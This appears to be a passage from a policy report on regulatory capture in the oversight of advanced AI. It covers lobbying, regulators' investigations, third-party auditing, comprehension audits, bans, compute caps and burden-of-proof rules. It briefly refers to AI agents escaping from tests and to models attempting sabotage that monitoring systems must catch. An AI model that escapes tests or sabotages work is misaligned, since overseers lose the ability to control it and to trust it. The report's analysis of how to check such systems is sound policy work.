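Fixed rules would help more here than in the other American cases. Congress could require the centre to publish its results by a set date and give its director a fixed term. The publication rule would be more reliable, since anyone can see whether a report has appeared. Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner shows that legal protection against removal doesn't always keep an official in the job.

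### Lobbying, campaign money and changes of job

The companies have the usual means of gaining influence and have spent more on them each year. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. That is still little for a company of its size, and a chief executive may achieve more by calling the president, which costs nothing.

Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the White House accord for the company. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

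Despite this spending, industry campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections and groups that favour safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It adds that AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local contests, so the Democrats' large victory probably explains much of this result. Anthropic had also paid for part of the campaign for safety rules, so the result wasn't a defeat for company money in general.

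Election results are also an imperfect measure of what donations achieve. A legislator who saw $125 million in donations may decide not to introduce bills the industry opposes, even after the industry's candidates lose.

People also move between the government and the industry, as Sacks and Cooksey did. Neither move broke any rule that the reports mention. The moves show that former officials can help the industry reach or understand the government, but not that either man made lenient decisions in office to get a job. Testing that would require something like the patent study, and AI officials have made too few decisions so far for such a study.

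### Investigations on both sides of the Atlantic

Regulators have also begun to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and might change how the company designs its models.

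A fully captured government would not investigate two of its leading AI companies. But the commission could close the investigation without acting. The investigation could also be a way to put political pressure on companies, and Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration make that possibility harder to dismiss. The commission is applying a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which is a standard. Without the discretion that standard gives it, the commission would have had to wait for Congress to write a rule about AI agents escaping from tests.

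The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting on 4 December 2026. Since August the commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies' best defence may be a fixed rule, the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that it covers the tests in which the agents escaped, as The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, officials could not act strictly even if they wanted to, however dangerous the incident was. The exemption might then also protect much automated AI research, since most of it happens before a company puts any model on the market.

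## Private auditors paid by the companies they examine

A government that can't hire enough AI specialists could require AI companies to hire outside examiners. The examiners would have the skills that officials lack, and the government would only have to check the examiners. Unlike Boeing's certifiers, they would work for separate organisations. But they would still depend on the companies for income or access, so the arrangement could narrow the expertise gap while creating a new route to regulatory capture.

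### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of the idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy the services the paper describes.

They think current approaches to AI regulation fail in two ways. Legislatures and agencies can't turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough. If governments leave the technical details to industry, companies make value judgements that voters should control, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation.

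Hadfield and Clark would divide the work differently:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as an accident rate, or as a principle.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each company must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government keeps checking the results, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

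The private regulators could write rules, monitor companies and fine them. In theory they would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because they would all have to achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract investment in better tools for monitoring AI, which they think governments are badly placed to invent.

The main example is testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government expert group would license only testing companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not do so, and the group would decide what counted as high confidence. The government would therefore still be applying a standard, but to the testing companies instead of the models.

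Automated AI research is a harder case because the outcome is difficult to measure. Road accidents are common enough for a government to compare the crash rates of cars overseen by different private regulators. A catastrophe caused by automated research should never happen, so a careless examiner and an excellent one could both go years without one.

The government would need something else to measure. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could test a private regulator of drones by trying to break into the drones' software. For automated research, officials could have an AI agent tamper with a harmless experiment and see whether the examiner noticed. After enough of these tests, they could compare examiners' failure rates, though an examiner that catches staged sabotage might still miss kinds that nobody had thought to test.

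### Where companies could gain influence

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their customers cheat. A company would have at least five ways to influence its examiner.

| Source of influence | How a company could use it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of examiner | Pick one with a reputation for leniency | Government assigns examiners |
| Payment | Offer too little for a thorough examination | Fixed fee from a common fund |
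| Repeat business | Drop an examiner who reports problems | Fixed terms and regular rotation |
| Access | Show less to a strict examiner | Legal right to records and staff |
| Licensing body | Lobby for easy criteria or a small budget | Published criteria and secure funding |

Examiners of AI companies would depend heavily on repeat business because they would have so few potential clients. An examiner with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark warn that a field with only two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators. They also argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. That is a good argument for AI in hiring or banking. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the government might have as many examiners to watch as companies.

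An examiner can depend on a company even without being paid by it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that outside evaluators may need a company's goodwill to keep their access to its models and data. A research group that published a harsh report might lose that access.

Hadfield and Clark cite two failures of this kind of regulation. The first is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. The second is the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing. They conclude that a government using private regulators still needs its own experts and a reliable budget, so private examiners can narrow the expertise gap but not close it.

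### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on these safeguards comes from Gujarat, where the pollution regulator relied on private auditors as well as its own inspectors. Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit. Until the state reformed the system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The system's formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed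 them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random to use it in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old system. The new one had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
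2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of factories complied, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. The auditors had put most of their figures just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

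Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where they didn't depend on the owner. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution was also lower at the factories under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most harshly. But the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and a few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping those readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

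The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of factories.

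The results persuaded the regulator to change its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work, as J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains.

Gujarat's pollution limits were fixed numbers, so vague law didn't cause the false reports. A company that chooses who measures its compliance can evade a fixed rule as well as a case-by-case standard. But the numerical limits made the dishonesty much easier to prove, because someone else could repeat the measurements.

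In AI, a second examiner could repeat a test of a model's hacking skills or check the logs for unapproved training runs. It would be much harder to check a finding that a company's safeguards make catastrophe acceptably unlikely, because two honest examiners could disagree.

### Licensed verifiers in the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would have CAISI certify private "independent verification organizations". Every developer of advanced models would have to hire one if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million.

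According to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the verifier would audit the developer at least twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says verifiers would assess whether a developer's safety framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator.

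This test closely resembles "unacceptable risk", and a private body would be the first to apply it. The verifier's discretion would depend on how the bill defines that phrase, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists among the defined terms. Verifiers would assess risks including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Automated research isn't listed separately, so a verifier would probably consider it only where it made one of the listed dangers worse.

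A developer that failed to report a potential hazard found by a verifier would face a $1 million penalty, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer that meets the revenue threshold. NetChoice, a technology industry group, still objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets.

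The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. State attorneys general could seek penalties under the federal law, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own. If a verifier were too lenient, fewer independent authorities could notice and act.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone measure drawn from the earlier draft. It keeps independent audits and varies the requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

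The June draft relies heavily on licensing to keep verifiers honest. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences for filing false reports, yet many filed them anyway. The threat of losing a licence is weak if nobody repeats the audits to check them. CAISI's director could request extra audits, but these would not solve the problem because the developer's own verifier would apparently carry them out.

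### How deeply an auditor looks

Private examiners can narrow the expertise gap only if they have enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposed four levels of assurance, from limited (level 1) to very high (level 4). According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors at level 2 and above have deep access to a company for months. These auditors examine its governance, security and safety processes as well as its AI systems, and can interview staff about how things work in practice.

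Some audits are much shallower. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The auditor checks whether a company has certain management processes, but not whether its staff understand the systems they are building. A law that just required "an independent audit" might accept either a shallow audit or a deeper one, and a company in a hurry would have good reason to choose the cheaper one.

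Bodkin, Hadfield and colleagues say that no existing scheme tests whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. They propose "comprehension audits", done mainly by outside auditors working inside the company. The auditors would follow the company's experiments and code and choose work to examine, some of it at random. They might choose a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, even if hundreds of AI agents did most of the work.

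The auditors would first study the work without telling the researchers responsible for it. They would then call the researchers at short notice to a meeting of about 90 minutes, much like the oral examination for a doctorate. The researchers would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

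To pass, the group would need at least one person who could answer each question about the design, the code and the research process. The standard for findings and results would be lower, and nobody would have to explain a model's internal workings better than the rest of the industry can. A failure would stop development of that work and the release of any system that depended on it, even for internal use, until the team had filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, a whole unit could lose its authority to release anything.

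### From a vague duty to a pass or a failure

If a law required "adequate human oversight" of automated research, an official who suspected that a team no longer understood its work would have to prove it, then argue about what the company should do. A comprehension audit would test something narrower, whether the people responsible can explain the work, and the consequences of each result would be set in advance.

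It would also put the burden of proof on the company, which tended to go with stricter decisions in nuclear licensing. A company would gain little by stalling. If the meeting didn't take place in time, the work would go on hold, just as it would if the team had failed. If the company appealed, the restrictions would stay in force until an audit review board decided.

But the auditors still have to grade the answers, and a team fails if it shows a "significant lack of understanding of important concepts". The auditors decide what is significant and what is important, so the grade is a judgement under a standard, even though its consequences work like a rule. The review board that hears appeals could be a regulator, an accrediting body or the company's own oversight team, and in the last case the company could end up judging itself.

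Bodkin and colleagues suggest measuring how much discretion the auditors have by running a trial in which each auditor grades the same meeting separately. Their ratings would have to agree at least 90% of the time. Strong agreement would show that the criteria were clear, but not that the auditors were strict, since two auditors who wanted to keep a client might both pass everyone.

The same problem limits what random sampling can achieve. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that the auditors recognise and report every failure. If they missed half of the failures by chance, 17 audits would still have about a 90% chance of finding one in the first case. If they had decided never to fail an important client, they would report no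 failures at that client however many audits they did.

Passing an audit would also be weak evidence that a project was safe. A team might fully understand a reckless project, and under the grading criteria, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension. A government could use the audits to enforce a duty to understand automated research, but it would need another test to identify research that was too risky to continue.

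Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to engage independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues want to begin with a voluntary trial in which a failure would not restrict the company's work. Such a trial would show whether auditors can do the job, but not whether they would stay strict when a failure could delay a valuable model.

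### How the American proposals compare with Gujarat

The Great American AI Act has the developer hire its own verifier, the practice that the Gujarat experiment ended. Under the White House accord, companies also choose the auditors they must hire by 31 December. Anthropic's framework would begin the same way, though it suggests random assignment as a later improvement. Bodkin and colleagues say a mandatory outside audit would be a strong protection if the company can't pick the auditor, but they would also let companies start with internal auditors.

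Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can examine an advanced AI developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If the government chose at random among three examiners, each would expect to examine every company eventually and might want to stay on good terms with all of them.

Paying examiners centrally looks easier to copy. A government could charge every large developer a fee and pay the examiners from those fees, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges nuclear companies. The companies would still bear the cost, but none could reward or punish a particular examiner. A second team could also repeat a random sample of the work, at least where the findings were factual.

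The accord is also vague about what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might help design a company's safety controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent review of auditors' work.

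These are sensible suggestions, but Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Schellman also issued the ISO 42001 certificates that Anthropic and OpenAI hold, according to records that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Strict qualifications could make audits more reliable, but they could also keep newer competitors out of the market, as Stigler argued occupational licences do. A lawmaker could reasonably adopt the rule on conflicts of interest while asking other experts which qualifications an auditor needs.

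### Should the government do the checking first?

Supporters of independent checks disagree about who should do them first. ARI wants the government to start, because an independent private market "does not yet exist". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that approved private bodies gradually take over if a healthy market develops, with the government keeping the power to act whenever they fail.

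The government may not have enough staff to examine AI companies itself. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act prefer private verifiers because they expect them to adapt faster than the government. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Washington Examiner that not relying on verifiers would be riskier than relying on them. But a system of private verifiers still needs officials. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the bill would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

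In the trial proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, two full-time auditors would carry out about 22 comprehension audits at one company in three months. Doing this all year at five companies would take roughly ten auditors. They would cost about $4.6 million a year, based on the roughly $457,000 per employee implied by IFP's recommended budget for CAISI. That is nearly half of CAISI's current $10 million budget, but very little compared with what the companies spend on research. Recruiting ten people with the right skills might be harder than paying for them.

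Even this small team could later do a lot to improve private auditing. Officials who had carried out audits would know what a good one looked like, and could check the private examiners' work by repeating a sample of it. That favours ARI's sequence, provided Congress pays for the staff. But government auditors would be more exposed to political pressure as long as CAISI's officials report informally to the White House.

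## Prohibitions, numerical limits and safeguards on discretion

Good auditors can tell a government what a company is doing, but lawmakers still have to decide what to prohibit and how much of that decision to leave to officials. They could ban the most dangerous work, set a numerical limit on it, or let officials judge each project under rules that restrict how they decide.

To compare these approaches, suppose a company has finished a strong new model and requests permission for it to run the research for its successor. The model would choose the experiments, write the code and start the training runs. Twelve researchers would supervise it and could stop it at any time.

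### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban covers building superintelligence as well as deploying it, so it would apply to work inside a company. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if its cognitive performance is better than people's in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

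The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's framework. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

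The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and even some AI safety campaigners withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI worked with a parliamentary lawyer on a similar bill, the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors.

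### What the ban leaves to judgement

Even a ban on superintelligence requires judgment, because someone has to measure whether a system is superintelligent. Suppose the ban covers any model that outperforms people on more than half of the tasks tested. A model that does better on 48 of 90 tasks, or 53%, is illegal. If officials add ten tasks on which it does worse than people, the figure falls to 48% and the model is legal. Officials would also have to choose which people to compare it with, since a model might beat the average adult at a task but lose to a specialist.

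The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed the wording themselves. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published before they introduced the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals people at a third of all tasks might fall under that wording but not under the bill's "most". An industry that wanted a weaker ban could ask for a change of this size, and few voters would notice, though there is no sign that companies asked for this one.

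The other half of the definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer that ability from narrower tests, much as they would under an "unacceptable risk" standard.

Long prison sentences make the vagueness a bigger problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids, and they tend to resolve serious doubt about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors might therefore use the ban only in extreme cases, by which time it could be too late.

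The bill also deals with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, while Stan reports that the sponsors' summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban on systems with the capacity to deceive could cover most of the industry, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. Officials would then have to choose which companies to pursue, which would give them as much discretion as a vague standard.

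The pause would bar the company with the request from training the successor if that takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and an inspector could check this from records of computing use. But much AI research consists of experiments on small models, each far below the threshold. Unless the law treats those experiments as part of developing an advanced system, the model could spend the whole pause looking for better training methods.

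After the pause, the department would judge the company's plan under rules that nobody has written yet. The bill would then work like reactor licensing, and most of the questions about case-by-case standards would arise again. The clause on self-modification might not settle the request either, because a model that trains a separate successor arguably does not modify its own functions.

Under the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, companies would have to wait until the department had its staff, so they would want Congress to fund the department. That is a better incentive than the one in OpenAI's plan, under which companies could gain from an underfunded testing centre.

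They would also want somebody to declare the department "fully staffed" and its rules "clear" as early as possible. A president who disliked regulation could make that declaration after hiring a small team and publishing a few pages of rules. One who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty. Congress could also end the pause by statute, as it did when it lifted Boeing's crew-alerting deadline days before the deadline took effect.

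### Compute caps and delays

Lawmakers could avoid defining superintelligence by limiting the inputs to AI research. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues for two such limits. One would cap the computing power that companies may use for research on making AI more capable, and the other would make companies wait for a set period before using a new model for AI research.

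The delay slows the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose the first successor takes 12 months to develop, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Four successors would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total. With a six-month wait before each round of research, they would take 46.5 months. Each round would take at least six months, however capable the models become.

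This assumes that research stops during the wait. In practice the company would keep using an older model, so the delay would slow the loop less. The delay would still give outsiders time to test each model before the company relied on it, whereas the government's 30 days of early access may begin after months of internal use.

An inspector could check the delay by comparing dates if everyone agreed when a model was finished. But companies keep training their models after the main run, sometimes for months. If the delay starts at the end of the main run, a company can declare an early version finished and improve it while it waits. Restarting the delay after every change would penalise a company for fixing a security flaw. A law could restart it only after a "material" change, but that would again allow the kind of argument Boeing used to keep the 737's old alerts.

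The cap has a similar weakness because the same chips can serve customers, run safety tests or train a more capable model, and a meter on the data centre can't show which work counts towards the limit. Some experiments also have two purposes. A study of how to make a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful, and the company would have good reason to classify it as safety research. A cap on all computing would be much easier to check, but it would also restrict the use of AI in medicine and business.

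A fixed cap on computing also weakens as methods improve. If the amount of useful research companies can do with the same computing triples each year, the cap permits 27 times as much after three years. To keep the limit equally strict, lawmakers would have to cut it by two-thirds every year or ask an agency to estimate the improvement, which would require the companies' data.

IFP recommends a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to build technology for verifying how companies use their computing. The plan includes a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. Such technology would make numerical limits far more practical, but companies would be helping to design the tools used to measure their own computing.

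IFP doesn't endorse a cap, but its version of "pacing" also depends on thresholds. The government would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making automated research safer.

IFP's plan would give a company less reason to fight the regulator's decision than if it had to switch off its chips, an advantage IFP doesn't mention. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company has less reason to influence a regulator when less of its profit depends on the decision. Under IFP's plan, the company would lose some of its lead over competitors but could still earn money from its chips.

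IFP also thinks that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about AI reach a compromise. Someone who expects automated research to stay fairly slow gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if the research becomes very fast. The same reasoning favours legislating early to protect against capture, since companies have less to lobby for when they don't yet know which of them will reach a limit first.

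The company with the request would probably ask for a waiver. Many laws with numerical caps allow waivers because lawmakers know they can't foresee every case. The company might argue that a Chinese competitor was about to overtake it, and officials would have to decide whether this was true and whether it justified the risk. The cap wouldn't make either question easier to answer. But the company would have to request the waiver by a certain date, and if the law required waivers to be published, the public would know the company had received one.

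### When a concrete limit drifts from the risk

One AI researcher in the survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger raised an objection that applies to limits like these. The researcher thought that a more concrete red line is more "decoupled" from the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

The objection is serious. The danger depends on how fast AI is improving, what it can do and whether people can still control it. These are hard to measure, so lawmakers set limits on operations, months or approvals instead. Companies then have a reason to find methods that stay within the limits, which makes the limits a worse guide to the danger.

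For example, a company could comply fully with a rule requiring human approval even if its supervisors understood very little of what they approved. Suppose the model in the request proposes 2,000 experiments a day and the 12 supervisors divide the approvals among themselves. In an eight-hour day, each supervisor would have less than three minutes per experiment.

Still, the survey is limited evidence, because it covers only 25 people and the remark about decoupling comes from one of them. Researchers who doubt that anyone can define a perfect line might still prefer a crude one to an official's judgement. The objection also applies to standards, because an official who must decide whether a risk is "unacceptable" will soon look for something to measure.

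Lawmakers can also choose which way a crude limit errs. A narrow limit lets companies carry out some dangerous work, while a broad one stops some harmless work but is harder to get round. The 10²⁵ threshold is broad, and a government that feared catastrophe more than delay could defend it even though many of the models it covers are safe.

### Principles first, rules later

A middle course is to start with general principles and replace them with rules as knowledge improves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for the most advanced AI. Governments would require companies to follow principles for safe development, have regulators and third parties supervise the companies closely, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They would write a few specific rules immediately and add more over time.

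The reasoning is similar to Kaplow's, with the added worry that specific rules encourage companies to comply superficially. The right balance can also differ between requirements. For instance, a rule on reporting incidents might work now, while a rule on how to test for sabotage might be premature.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and accept that, if some of these assumptions are wrong, more rules might be better. The two especially relevant to capture are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are nevertheless better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

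The second assumption is plausible up to a point. An official who couldn't design a system for catching sabotage by AI agents could easily notice that a company had none. Noticing that a company has a bad one is much harder, particularly if the company's own engineers chose the tests. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still misjudged MCAS.

A regulator weak enough to be captured is therefore poorly placed to supervise the first stage, when the law is vaguest and its staff know least. Schuett and colleagues anticipate this problem, so they recommend close supervision and more capacity alongside the principles. But a legislature can pass principles quickly, while building capacity takes years. Two years after they made the recommendation, CAISI still had a budget of only $10 million. A government that adopted the principles without the supervision and capacity would leave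 companies to decide what the principles required.

The later stage, when the regulator turns mature practice into rules, could also go wrong. That practice is mostly the companies' own, and a weak regulator may write it into law without being able to tell which parts protect the public and which merely suit the companies. The companies may also prefer to keep the principles vague, in which case the regulator may never write the rules. A legislature could guard against that delay by setting a date on which a strict default applies unless the agency has written something better.

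While a regulator is weak, it is better to start with a few crude limits that it can enforce without judging risk. The regulator could require companies to notify it before a model takes over a new part of their research, to keep complete logs, and to show that people can halt the work. Officials could get more discretion as they learn to use it. This approach is compatible with Schuett and colleagues' proposal, which allows for some early rules, but it relies more on those rules.

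The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would help officials learn by having the government track how well advanced AI systems can do AI research on their own. Whitesides's office argues that the government currently has no reliable way to do this, and that no federal agency had advance warning of a recent incident in which an AI system broke out of an internal test. Monitoring alone would not stop the company in the example, but officials would know what its model could do before the request arrived.

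### The same request under three laws

Suppose Congress chose among three simple laws. One bans companies from letting a model run the research for its successor. Another caps the computing power that models may use for such research but allows waivers in the national interest. The third forbids research that poses an unacceptable risk and lets officials decide case by case whether the risk is unacceptable.

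| | Ban | Cap with waivers | Case-by-case standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must know | Whether the model or its supervisors are running the research | How much computing the research uses, and whether there is a good case for a waiver | What the model can do, how well the company can control it, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Where pressure enters | When Congress writes or repeals the ban, and when officials interpret "run" | When Congress sets the cap, and whenever a company asks for a waiver | When officials choose the tests, and in every decision |
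| What an outsider can check | Whether the work continues, if inspectors or staff can report it | The total used and the list of waivers, if the agency publishes them | Whether officials gave reasons, but rarely whether they were right |

The ban needs the least knowledge, but it depends heavily on what counts as "running" research. The company could have its supervisors approve each day's plan and argue that they were running the research. The change is also gradual. Anthropic's own measurements show that Claude takes part in much more of the company's research than it leads, and an official would have to decide where between taking part and leading "running" begins. A ban would also block useful work that the company could have shown to be safe.

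Under a cap on computing, officials can avoid difficult judgements until a company asks to exceed it. A waiver then becomes the most valuable thing the agency can give, and companies will concentrate their lobbying on it. A law could reduce this pressure by making each waiver expire after a few months and limiting how many the agency may grant in a year. If the agency could grant only two a year, competitors would have a strong reason to scrutinise each other's requests.

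The standard can produce the best decision if the official is well informed and independent, because it lets the official distinguish this project from a more dangerous one. But it also gives the company the most to gain from influencing the official. Each remaining safeguard is meant to prevent a particular form of that influence.

### Making the company prove its case

Putting the burden of proof on the company gives it less to gain from withholding information. If the official can't tell whether the model is safe enough to run the research, the official must refuse permission until the company produces better evidence. The best support comes from nuclear licensing, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused Oklo's application because the company hadn't supplied enough information.

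The burden of proof works only if someone also decides how much proof is enough. Suppose the company stages 100 attempts at sabotage by its model and its monitoring system catches all of them. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system misses fewer than about 3% of such attempts. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 attempts with no misses. An official can therefore lower the standard by accepting the smaller test, even if the law stays the same.

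The safeguard also restricts harmless projects that are hard to assess. A small company may not be able to afford the tests, and a large one may come to value them as a barrier against competitors.

### Published reasons and public comment

Requiring officials to publish their reasons makes favours harder to hide. Outsiders could check much of the NRC's reasoning on Oklo, but not on Davis-Besse. Even so, a skilled official can write plausible reasons for almost any result.

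Reasons are more informative if the official commits to part of them in advance. Before seeing the company's test results, the official could publish which results would lead to a refusal, such as a monitoring system missing more than one in 1,000 staged attacks. Outsiders could later compare the decision with that commitment. The standard would then be close to a rule for that case, but the agency could still choose a different figure for the next one.

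Public comment is meant to stop officials from hearing only one side. American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before adopting it. In the evidence reviewed by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later work by Yackee and colleagues found that they did. In a survey, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which large companies can most easily supply.

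Influence is hard to see in agencies' published responses to comments. Love studied 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited and rejected comments from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect the rule in court. Many ordinary people comment, but they seldom provide much detail. Tran and colleagues discarded 10,452 comments on AI policy as too short to be substantive, and about 80% of those came from individuals.

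The duty to seek public comment applies to general rules, so an agency applying a case-by-case standard to one company's request usually doesn't have to ask the public. Congress could extend the duty to requests like the one in the example. Rival companies, academics and former employees might then point out a flaw the agency had missed, but they would need to see the evidence to comment usefully.

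### Court review after Loper Bright

Judges can correct an agency that reads the law too generously. Until 2024, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice called Chevron deference after the 1984 case that established it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

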